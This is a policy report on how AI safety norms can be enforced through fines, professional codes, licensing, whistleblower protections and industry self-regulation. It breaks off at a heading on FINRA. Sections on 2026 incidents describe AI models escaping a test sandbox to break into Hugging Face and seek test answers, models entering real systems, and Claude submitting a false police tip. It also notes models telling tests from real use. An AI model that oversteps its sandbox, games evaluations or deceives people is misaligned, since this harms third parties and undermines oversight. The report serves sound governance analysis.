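# How safety norms for AI developers become enforceable: professional codes, regulators, political pressure and law

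## What makes a safety norm enforceable?

AI safety standards are rules for how companies should build, test and release AI systems that could do serious harm. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions and searching the web. Each law on the subject sets its own threshold for which companies count as frontier developers.

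A safety standard for AI developers usually covers testing, security, incident reports and limits on release. Developers test before release whether a model can, say, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Security means protecting the trained model from theft and isolating it from outside systems while staff test it. Incident reporting means telling the authorities, or the people affected, when something has gone wrong. A limit on release obliges the developer to hold a model back, or add safeguards, if the tests turn out badly. In 2025, several companies added safeguards before releasing new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report surveys the research, and over 30 countries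 and international organisations nominated its advisory panel.

Companies have mostly chosen these practices for themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated their own frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues write that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to turn parts of it into law.

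Safety work takes time, but the companies are racing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a race in which each company can slow its own pace but not its rivals'. A developer that pauses alone could lose years of work while its rivals carry on and the world gets no safer. In September 2026, the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A standard that companies follow only when it suits them does little to solve this problem.

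### Norms, codes, commitments, standards and laws

People use "standard" for several kinds of rule, which differ in who writes them and what happens to someone who breaks them.

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of an industry or profession should act, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Security researchers, for instance, expect one another to warn a software maker privately before publishing a flaw in its product. A researcher who ignores this expectation loses standing among colleagues but may face no other penalty.

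A professional code writes down these expectations for individuals, such as doctors or engineers. Its force depends on what the profession can do to a member who breaks it. A medical code has a great deal of force if the profession can expel a doctor and the law forbids an expelled doctor to practise.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that carries no penalty of its own if broken. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

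A technical standard is a detailed specification of how to do something, usually from a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization. It might set out the steps of a risk assessment or the thickness of insulation on a cable. Companies adopt it by choice unless a contract or statute makes it compulsory.

A law applies whether or not the company agrees to it, and courts and officials stand behind it.

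A document's title is a poor guide to which of these it is. In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft "code of conduct" under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. The company wrote these rules for its own software, and they have little in common with a medical code that can end a doctor's career. The draft is a form of self-regulation, in which companies or a profession write and police their own rules. A statute can also be weak if no authority has the staff or power to apply it. Here, "binding" means that someone outside the company can enforce a standard with a penalty or an order, and that the company cannot drop it at will.

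Rules can move from one kind to another. Banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks, and statute later made it binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI follow a similar path in three steps. First, a laboratory publishes who has the power to stop a model. Then a contract gives an outsider the power to stop it, and finally a law makes the arrangement binding. They compared fifty older mechanisms of control, from football referees to missile inspections, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only mechanisms that people still remember, so it cannot show how many single rules died out before anyone built on them.

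### Five conditions

Whatever its label, a standard binds a company only if five conditions hold together:

1. The duty is precise enough that a company can break it.
2. Someone outside the company is able to see the breach.
3. Someone is entitled to act on it.
4. The consequence is larger than the gain from the breach.
5. The company has no easy exit.

A speed limit on a well-policed road meets all five conditions. The limit is a number posted on a sign, cameras detect speeding, police enforce the limit, the fine outweighs the minutes saved, and drivers cannot opt out. "Please drive considerately" fails the first condition because almost any driver can claim to have done it.

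Many statements about AI safety are too vague to enforce. Nearly any amount of testing is compatible with a promise to test models thoroughly, but a company can be caught breaking a promise to run named tests before release and publish the results within 30 days. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that any laboratory that says it is under control should give a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. However, exact rules go out of date quickly in this field, and a company can satisfy a test that no longer measures much. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed even when the developer has run every required test.

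Breaches of safety norms are harder to detect in AI than in many older industries. If a factory pollutes a river, a neighbour can sample the water, but a skipped test or a misbehaving model inside a company's own network may leave no trace outside it. Outsiders then depend on what the company records and chooses to share.

An outsider who sees a problem also needs the authority to act on it. At most laboratories, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outsiders can ask questions, warn or publish, but they cannot stop anything. The researchers distinguish answerability, which means having to explain a decision, from accountability, which means that the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. A company that must publish a report on every accident, but faces no further consequences whatever the report contains, is answerable but not accountable.

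Companies can escape a safety norm in ways that are easy to overlook. A company can rewrite its own policy just before it would constrain the company, resign from an industry scheme, or move work to another country. If a rule covers only models on sale, a company can also avoid it by keeping a model for internal use. This gap matters in practice, since OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the July 2026 intrusion described below.

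### When a penalty deters

The comparison between consequence and gain has a simple mathematical form, which economists of crime have used since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s. Let *p* be the probability that a breach leads to a penalty, *F* the size of the penalty, and *G* what the company gains from the breach. A company that cares only about money will comply if

*p* × *F* > *G*

The probability *p* has two parts, because somebody must notice the breach and somebody must then act on it.

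In a hypothetical case, a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion can gain $200 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing its model three months early. Outsiders notice half of all such breaches, and the authority penalises half of those, so *p* is 0.25.

Suppose first that the law sets a fixed fine of $1 million. The expected cost of the breach is 0.25 × $1 million, or $250,000, against a gain of $200 million. Even if the authority caught and fined every offender, the company would still come out $199 million ahead.

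*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that European Union law caps fines for these companies at 3% of turnover. If a fine at that ceiling replaced the fixed sum, it would be $600 million, with an expected cost of $150 million. That is 600 times more than before but still too little to deter the company. With this fine, however, better detection would make a difference. The fine deters once *p* rises above one third, and at *p* = 0.5 the expected cost is $300 million. The fine also grows with the company, so it doesn't shrink relative to turnover as a fixed sum would.

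The actual fine may, however, be lower than the maximum. If the company expects the authority to settle for a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million, even certain punishment won't deter it from seeking a $200 million gain. The gain may also be much larger than that. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate from the news site The Information that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Companies with commitments on that scale have strong reasons to value a few months' lead.

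The formula leaves out some reasons for complying. Staff may follow a norm because they believe in it, and a company may fear for its reputation more than its finances. The formula also treats every harm as something a later payment can put right. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions exists only if someone can step in before the point of no return. For those decisions, an order to stop may be more useful than any fine.

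### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards to do so. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got out and searched for the answers to the test, including in Hugging Face's systems.

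OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model and partly to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed among themselves during the intrusion. The models kept trying even though they were mostly stuck on tasks that may have had no solution.

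Hugging Face suffered the most. The intruding models ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but the company was then still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. The intruding models also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four other services that they had entered during the incident. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network.

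Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, stopped it, and told the public on 16 July. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not tell whose model was responsible. It reported the attack to law enforcement as the work of persons unknown. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The public learned of OpenAI's part on 21 July.

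In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen models reaching the internet without permission. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, after the models' activity had knocked out an internal service. The leaders in charge of the incident did not understand what the models had been doing, and the tests resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days.

Most of these dates come from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the story was told. Hugging Face's notice supports the outline, though, and was written before the company knew who was responsible. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, also investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. On the day OpenAI came forward, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation in a statement that appeared in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused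 by one of its models* (2026). An injured party that works closely with the offender may not press for a penalty.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Stan called the Hugging Face intrusion the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. Related incidents had happened earlier without anyone noticing. Anthropic began to search its own records two days after OpenAI's admission, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the results on 30 July. Among 141,006 test runs, staff found six in which Anthropic's Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The circumstances differed from OpenAI's. A set-up mistake had left an internet connection open, and the models had been told that everything they saw was a simulation. The two organisations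 that Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected anything.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described milder cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier intrusions.

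One of the organisations, the Philadelphia police, identified itself. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, filled in a form on the police website and falsely indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who later found it in the site's records. The practical harm was therefore small, although the police pointed out that such cases involve grieving families. They also said that Anthropic had not informed them for months, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on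 7 October, 81 days after the event and two days before the company published its account.

These cases show a difficulty with *p* in the deterrence formula, because outsiders could connect each event to a developer only after the developer had searched its own records and come forward. Hugging Face saw the intrusion but could not identify the intruder. The organisations in Anthropic's July report that could be reached had seen nothing, and the Philadelphia police had the evidence in a spam folder. If penalties fall mainly on companies that come forward, other companies have a reason to search their records less carefully. A rule can reduce that temptation by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself, but only if someone can detect the concealment.

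## Can professional codes and licences bind the people who build AI?

A company can rarely hide a safety failure from its own engineers. Professional codes place duties on individual engineers, not on the company. If a doctor refuses an instruction because it would breach the medical code, the hospital can't give the job to someone without a licence. People who build AI have codes of ethics too, but they don't need a licence to do the work, so a company can replace someone who refuses with someone unlicensed.

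### How a profession enforces its code

Licensed practitioners have a legal monopoly in medicine, law and civil engineering. Practising medicine without a licence is an offence, and an official body, such as a state medical board in the United States or the General Medical Council in Britain, keeps a register of licensed doctors. Patients, colleagues and employers can complain to that body about any doctor on the register. It investigates, holds a hearing, and can warn the doctor, restrict their practice, or strike them off, which ends their medical career in that jurisdiction. Courts and bar associations discipline lawyers in much the same way.

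In civil engineering, American states require a licensed professional engineer to sign and seal the plans for most large structures, and building officials reject plans without a seal. The engineer who seals a design is personally responsible for it, even if someone else drew part of it. In 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into the crowded lobby and killed 114 people. A late change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on a key connection, and the engineering firm had approved the change without calculating whether the connection could bear it. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges, but Missouri revoked the licences of the engineer who had sealed the drawings and of the project engineer.

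This system meets most of the five conditions for a binding standard well. The board has authority to act, losing a licence usually costs more than any single breach could earn, and a doctor who moves must apply to another board, which will ask about past discipline. The codes are often broadly worded, but decades of decided cases have given them a fairly definite meaning. The system's weak point is detecting breaches, because boards depend largely on complaints and professionals are often reluctant to report one another.

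### What the ACM and IEEE can do to a member

The best-known codes in computing come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose members are mainly computer scientists and programmers, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which also covers electrical engineering. ACM's code is written for all computing professionals, including students, and to serve as a basis for action against violations (ACM, 2018). Everyone who joins IEEE agrees to follow its code, according to IEEE's *Ethical Guidelines & Policies*.

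The enforcement procedures ACM had in 2022 resembled those of a medical board. Anyone with a complaint about a member normally had 180 days to submit it. The chair of the ethics committee could drop the complaint at their sole discretion. Otherwise, staff or committee members interviewed the people involved and reviewed documents, ideally within six months. Sanctions included a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or from publishing in the society's journals, suspension and expulsion. A member who contested a sanction could get a hearing before the society's Council, where three-quarters of all Council members had to agree on both the violation and the sanction. A separate ACM committee now hears appeals, and its decision is final.

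The ACM keeps most of this confidential, though it may announce the result to its members. Its magazine, Communications of the ACM, acknowledges that some people think the society should publish more of its findings. A secret sanction can't deter other members or warn the sanctioned member's next employer.

Anyone with personal knowledge of a violation can file a complaint with IEEE, whose bylaws allow censure, suspension and expulsion (IEEE, 2022).

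Expulsion could hurt an academic whose career depends on conferences and journals, but an engineer at a frontier developer could keep the same job. The ACM has about 100,000 members, while there are tens of millions of software developers worldwide. Nobody has to belong to either society to train a frontier model, so anyone who dislikes the rules can resign or never join. The codes therefore fail the test of having no easy exit.

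The codes would also have added little after the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI isn't a member of the ACM, so a complaint would have had to name individual ACM members on its staff. The ACM's 2022 procedures let it decline a case if another organisation has a more substantial interest in it or a government is investigating, and Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

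### Does reading a code change what developers decide?

A code without effective sanctions could still work by changing how people think about their choices. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants read 11 short scenarios about ethical choices at work, on matters such as reporting a problem, collecting users' data and being honest with a customer, and stated how they would respond. The researchers told some participants to consider the ACM code and found no significant difference between their answers and those of a control group.

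The experiment measured only what people said they would do in imagined cases, shortly after they had looked at a document. Medical students spend years among people who take the code seriously and can lose their livelihood by breaking it. The sample of 168 was also too small to rule out a slight effect, and the researchers presented the work in a conference track for new ideas and emerging results. According to NC State University (2018), Murphy-Hill still thought the code worth having, but said the profession needed to find out what does promote ethical behaviour.

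It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research, notes that participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample for this comparison was very small, and people who follow such stories may have been more cautious to begin with. If the effect is real, AI engineers might learn more from an account of the Hugging Face intrusion than from a list of principles.

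### The attempt to license software engineers

In 1998, Texas became the first American state to recognise software engineering as a distinct branch of engineering with its own licence. People without that licence could no longer offer their services to the public there as software engineers.

In 1999 the ACM's leaders opposed licensing software engineers, concluding that it was premature and would do little to make software more reliable. Knowledge in the field was changing quickly, and engineers had no agreed set of methods that would make a program safe. The public might therefore trust a licence more than it deserved. In 2000 the ACM pulled out of a joint effort with the IEEE Computer Society to define the field's body of knowledge, because the work had become tied to licensing.

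The IEEE and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) disagreed and backed a national licensing exam, first offered in 2013. Across its first five sittings, 81 candidates took it. The council that runs America's engineering exams dropped the exam after April 2019.

Few software engineers had a reason to take the exam. Employers seldom asked for the licence, and most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. This "industrial exemption" would also cover most technical staff at an AI company. The exam's failure shows that engineers won't go to much trouble for a licence they don't need, but it is weak evidence of how a compulsory licence would work.

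### Would a licence or an oath work for AI?

An oath would be easier to introduce than a licence. In 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni drafted a version of the Hippocratic oath for people who work on AI. It might help engineers who already want to object by giving them a public promise to cite. But there is no register from which people who break the oath could be removed, and the experiment by McNamara and colleagues gives little reason to expect the words alone to have much effect.

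A compulsory licence could do more. Suppose a law required a licensed engineer to sign off before a developer released a frontier model or tested one with its safeguards lowered. A manager can overrule an ordinary safety engineer, but if a licensed engineer refused to sign, the company would have to find another willing to risk their career. The law would also ease competitive pressure, since rivals subject to it would need a signature too.

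If an engineer had been required to certify the test environment before OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026, that engineer would have had a strong personal reason to find out what the models had been doing. The engineer might still have signed in good faith, understanding no more than the company's leaders did. A licensing board would then have had to decide whether a competent engineer would have known better.

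For AI, boards would often have no settled body of knowledge to base that judgement on. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a steel connection and compare it with a published limit, but no comparable calculation exists for how a frontier model will behave outside its tests. An exam written this year could also be out of date within two years. Licensing could start with narrower tasks, such as isolating a test environment or protecting a trained model from theft, where computer security already has established practices. That would cover part of what went wrong in July, but it wouldn't show whether a model is safe to release.

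Another objection is that companies make the important decisions, not individual engineers. NSPE (2024) describes the Volkswagen case, in which a car's software met pollution limits only when it detected an inspection. Some of the engineers objected, but the company carried on and later paid billions in fines. Hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier model, but executives set the budget and the release date. A compulsory signature partly answers this objection because it gives one engineer a veto. However, the company would still choose and pay that engineer, and could look for someone agreeable.

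Licensing is also harder to enforce for AI because the work can move. Missouri can require a Missouri licence for engineering work on bridges built there, but an AI developer can train a model in one country with staff in several others and sell it worldwide over the internet. A government could close much of this gap by requiring a licensed professional's signature for every model sold in its territory, wherever it was trained. That rule would still miss models that developers keep for internal use.

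### Protection for employees who speak up

Under the ACM code, members who see signs of a dangerous risk have a duty to report it, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders don't act. Without a licence to give them leverage, they depend on employment law for protection, and most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

Employers can also use money to keep staff quiet. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece that calls for stronger laws. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter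 complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protected people who reported lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

California addressed part of this complaint in September 2025 with SB 53, which also requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws). The risk must also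 take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

Earlier drafts of the bill protected contractors, board members and all employees, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 cut the list, the San Francisco Public Press found in an investigation that December. American laws for aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. Gandhi said that AI companies feared for their trade secrets, and that the more people the law protected, the more might use it unfairly against the companies.

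SB 53 protects employees who report that a company has broken the law itself, for example by misleading the public about its safety policy. California's general whistleblower law extends this protection to all employees, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The newspaper therefore overstated the law's limits when it reported that employees are protected only if harm has already occurred or they predict a catastrophe. Employees who predict a catastrophe need only "reasonable cause to believe" their prediction, though one critic suggested that they must prove it.

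The complaints about contractors and the high threshold are harder to answer. Frontier developers often hire contractors to search their models for dangerous behaviour, but SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that, read literally, the law also doesn't protect a warning about a danger that could kill 49 people. An engineer who sees an early sign of trouble can rarely estimate how many people might die, and may keep quiet for fear that the danger falls below the threshold.

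When a team saw models reaching the internet without permission in late May 2026, an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn the authorities would have had difficulty relying on SB 53. The law covers dangers such as a model escaping control or carrying out a cyberattack, but the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The intrusion that followed fell far short of both. Reporting a breach of the company's own safety policy might have been safer, if the employee could identify one.

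SB 53 helps employees who do qualify prove retaliation in court. They have to show that their report contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. Putting this burden on the company matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Early in 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and that outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right.

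The official penalty for retaliation is small. California's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, and a company at that threshold takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. The penalty, *F* in the deterrence formula, is so low that even certain punishment would hardly matter. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat, since a court can award damages or temporarily block a dismissal.

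The European Union protects a wider group. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees providers of general-purpose AI models, opened an anonymous reporting channel that employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to describe its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Users can answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. At first they had little protection beyond this confidentiality. According to Pingen, the EU's general whistleblower law, which bans retaliation, would apply to reports about the AI Act from 2 August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco can also report to the AI Office, but European law may offer little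 protection against an American employer in an American court.

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both proposals were still before Congress in August, when Sayidali and colleagues argued that such a law could have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government about the Hugging Face intrusion before it happened. Employees who leave can also influence lawmakers. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus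 through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive for a separate Senate safety bill.

The laws and the Senate bill differ as follows:

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Violations of law, including SB 53 |
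| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 |
| EU whistleblower law, as applied to the AI Act | People with a work connection to the company, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed as of August 2026) | AI employees; contractors too in the defence bill version | Substantial and specific danger, or violations of law |

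### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

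The researchers disagree. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

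The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled, and Korbak says he got no further details. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, even to an outside evaluator it invited in, since the evaluator may see trade secrets or security flaws. But if the rules on what staff may tell an evaluator are unclear, cautious employees will say less and the evaluator will learn less, which would undercut Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

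SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is correct. It covers disclosures to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. METR, a private non-profit, is none of these. To be protected, an employee with the same concerns would have to report them to someone on that list and have reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken SB 53 or was creating a catastrophic risk.

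## Can rival AI companies enforce a safety rule on one another?

An AI company can't replace its competitors the way it can replace an engineer who objects. Rival developers understand the technology, hire one another's staff and share the blame when one of them has a serious accident, so they have good reasons to want a common safety rule. But each would gain by breaking the rule while the others kept it. The rule therefore needs a penalty for cheating, and competition law forbids some of the most effective penalties.

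### Why each company gains from cheating

Suppose companies A and B agree to test every new model for three months before release. Each can keep the rule or secretly cut the testing short. If only one cuts it short, that company reaches the market first and takes customers from its rival. If both do, neither gets ahead, and both lose money through accidents and public distrust. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions of dollars, first without a penalty and then with a $50 million penalty for cutting the testing short.

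| What the companies do | A's profit | B's profit | A's profit with penalty | B's profit with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only A cuts testing | 140 | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| Only B cuts testing | 40 | 140 | 40 | 90 |
| Both cut testing | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |

Without a penalty, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more by breaking the rule whether or not the other keeps it. Breaking it raises A's profit from 100 to 140 if B keeps the rule, and from 40 to 60 if B breaks it. B faces the same choice, so both break the rule and earn 60, although each would have earned 100 if both had kept it.

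With the penalty, A earns more by keeping the rule whatever B does. To have this effect, the penalty must exceed $40 million, the most either company can gain by cheating. A $30 million penalty would stop A from cheating if B had already cheated, but not if B was complying, so one company would probably cheat while the other complied.

These figures assume that every breach is punished. If only half are, the penalty must exceed $80 million, by the same formula as for a government fine (*p* × *F* > *G*). This is a problem for industry associations, whose harshest sanction is usually expulsion. If membership is worth $10 million a year to A, the threat of losing it won't outweigh a $40 million gain.

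Rivals can sometimes keep a bargain without any formal penalty because they compete year after year. Suppose each company keeps the rule until the other breaks it, and then permanently cuts testing. A company that cheats gains $40 million this year but loses $40 million in every later year. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar of next year's profit. The later losses are then worth 40*δ*/(1 − *δ*) million dollars today, which is at least as much as the gain when *δ* is 0.5 or more. Most companies value next year's dollar at far more than 50 cents, so the bargain should hold.

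However, it holds only if the rival notices the breach soon, and breaches in AI are hard to see. It also assumes that the competition will continue. A company may believe that the first developer to build a self-improving AI will win the market for good. Such a company would have little reason to fear a rival's later retaliation.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the reputation of the whole American chemical industry, since most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

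*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, with no outside check required. A board member of the industry association that ran the programme described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

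King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others in the same line of business, allowing for size.

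Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, though this difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved no faster after the programme began than before it, while non-members began improving faster. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme did little good than that it did harm. Members may also have looked worse at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

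Companies that chose to join may have differed from the rest in ways the data didn't capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that wouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join, but it wouldn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

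By this method, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of progress. The method is unreliable if lessons from New Jersey also help Dow clean up in Louisiana. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction from membership, but it found an increase, of 7–9%, in only some versions of the analysis, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

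The same two economists estimated that membership reduced industrial accidents by about two-thirds, a much better result than they found for pollution. This may be because pollution mostly harms people outside the company, while an explosion kills the company's own workers and destroys its own plant. A company therefore has its own reasons to follow good advice on preventing explosions, even if nobody can punish it for ignoring it.

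The association later tightened the programme. From 2005 every participant needed certification from an independent body, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every American nuclear utility, because another accident anywhere might have turned the public against all nuclear plants. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote about INPO in his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*.

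INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities to each plant about every two years. The team watches the operators at work, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but has shown them to the utilities' chief executives at a yearly meeting, where those with the worst plants have to face their peers.

A bad grade also costs money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, requires reactor owners to carry property insurance. A utility that left INPO would therefore have trouble insuring its reactors and could lose the right to run them.

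Peer pressure alone still failed at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised it for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then reviewed the company's recovery plan and, in early 1988, told its leaders that senior management was at fault. The chief executive and the president both left that year, and the plant restarted in 1989. INPO's criticism had far more effect once the company needed the regulator's permission to reopen.

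INPO can also call in the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox write that by 2000 INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant runs, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to around one in the early 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so the drop can't all be credited to INPO. INPO's members also had less reason to cheat than AI companies do. Most were regulated regional monopolies, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by helping one in Ohio.

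### Brokers and the law behind FINRA

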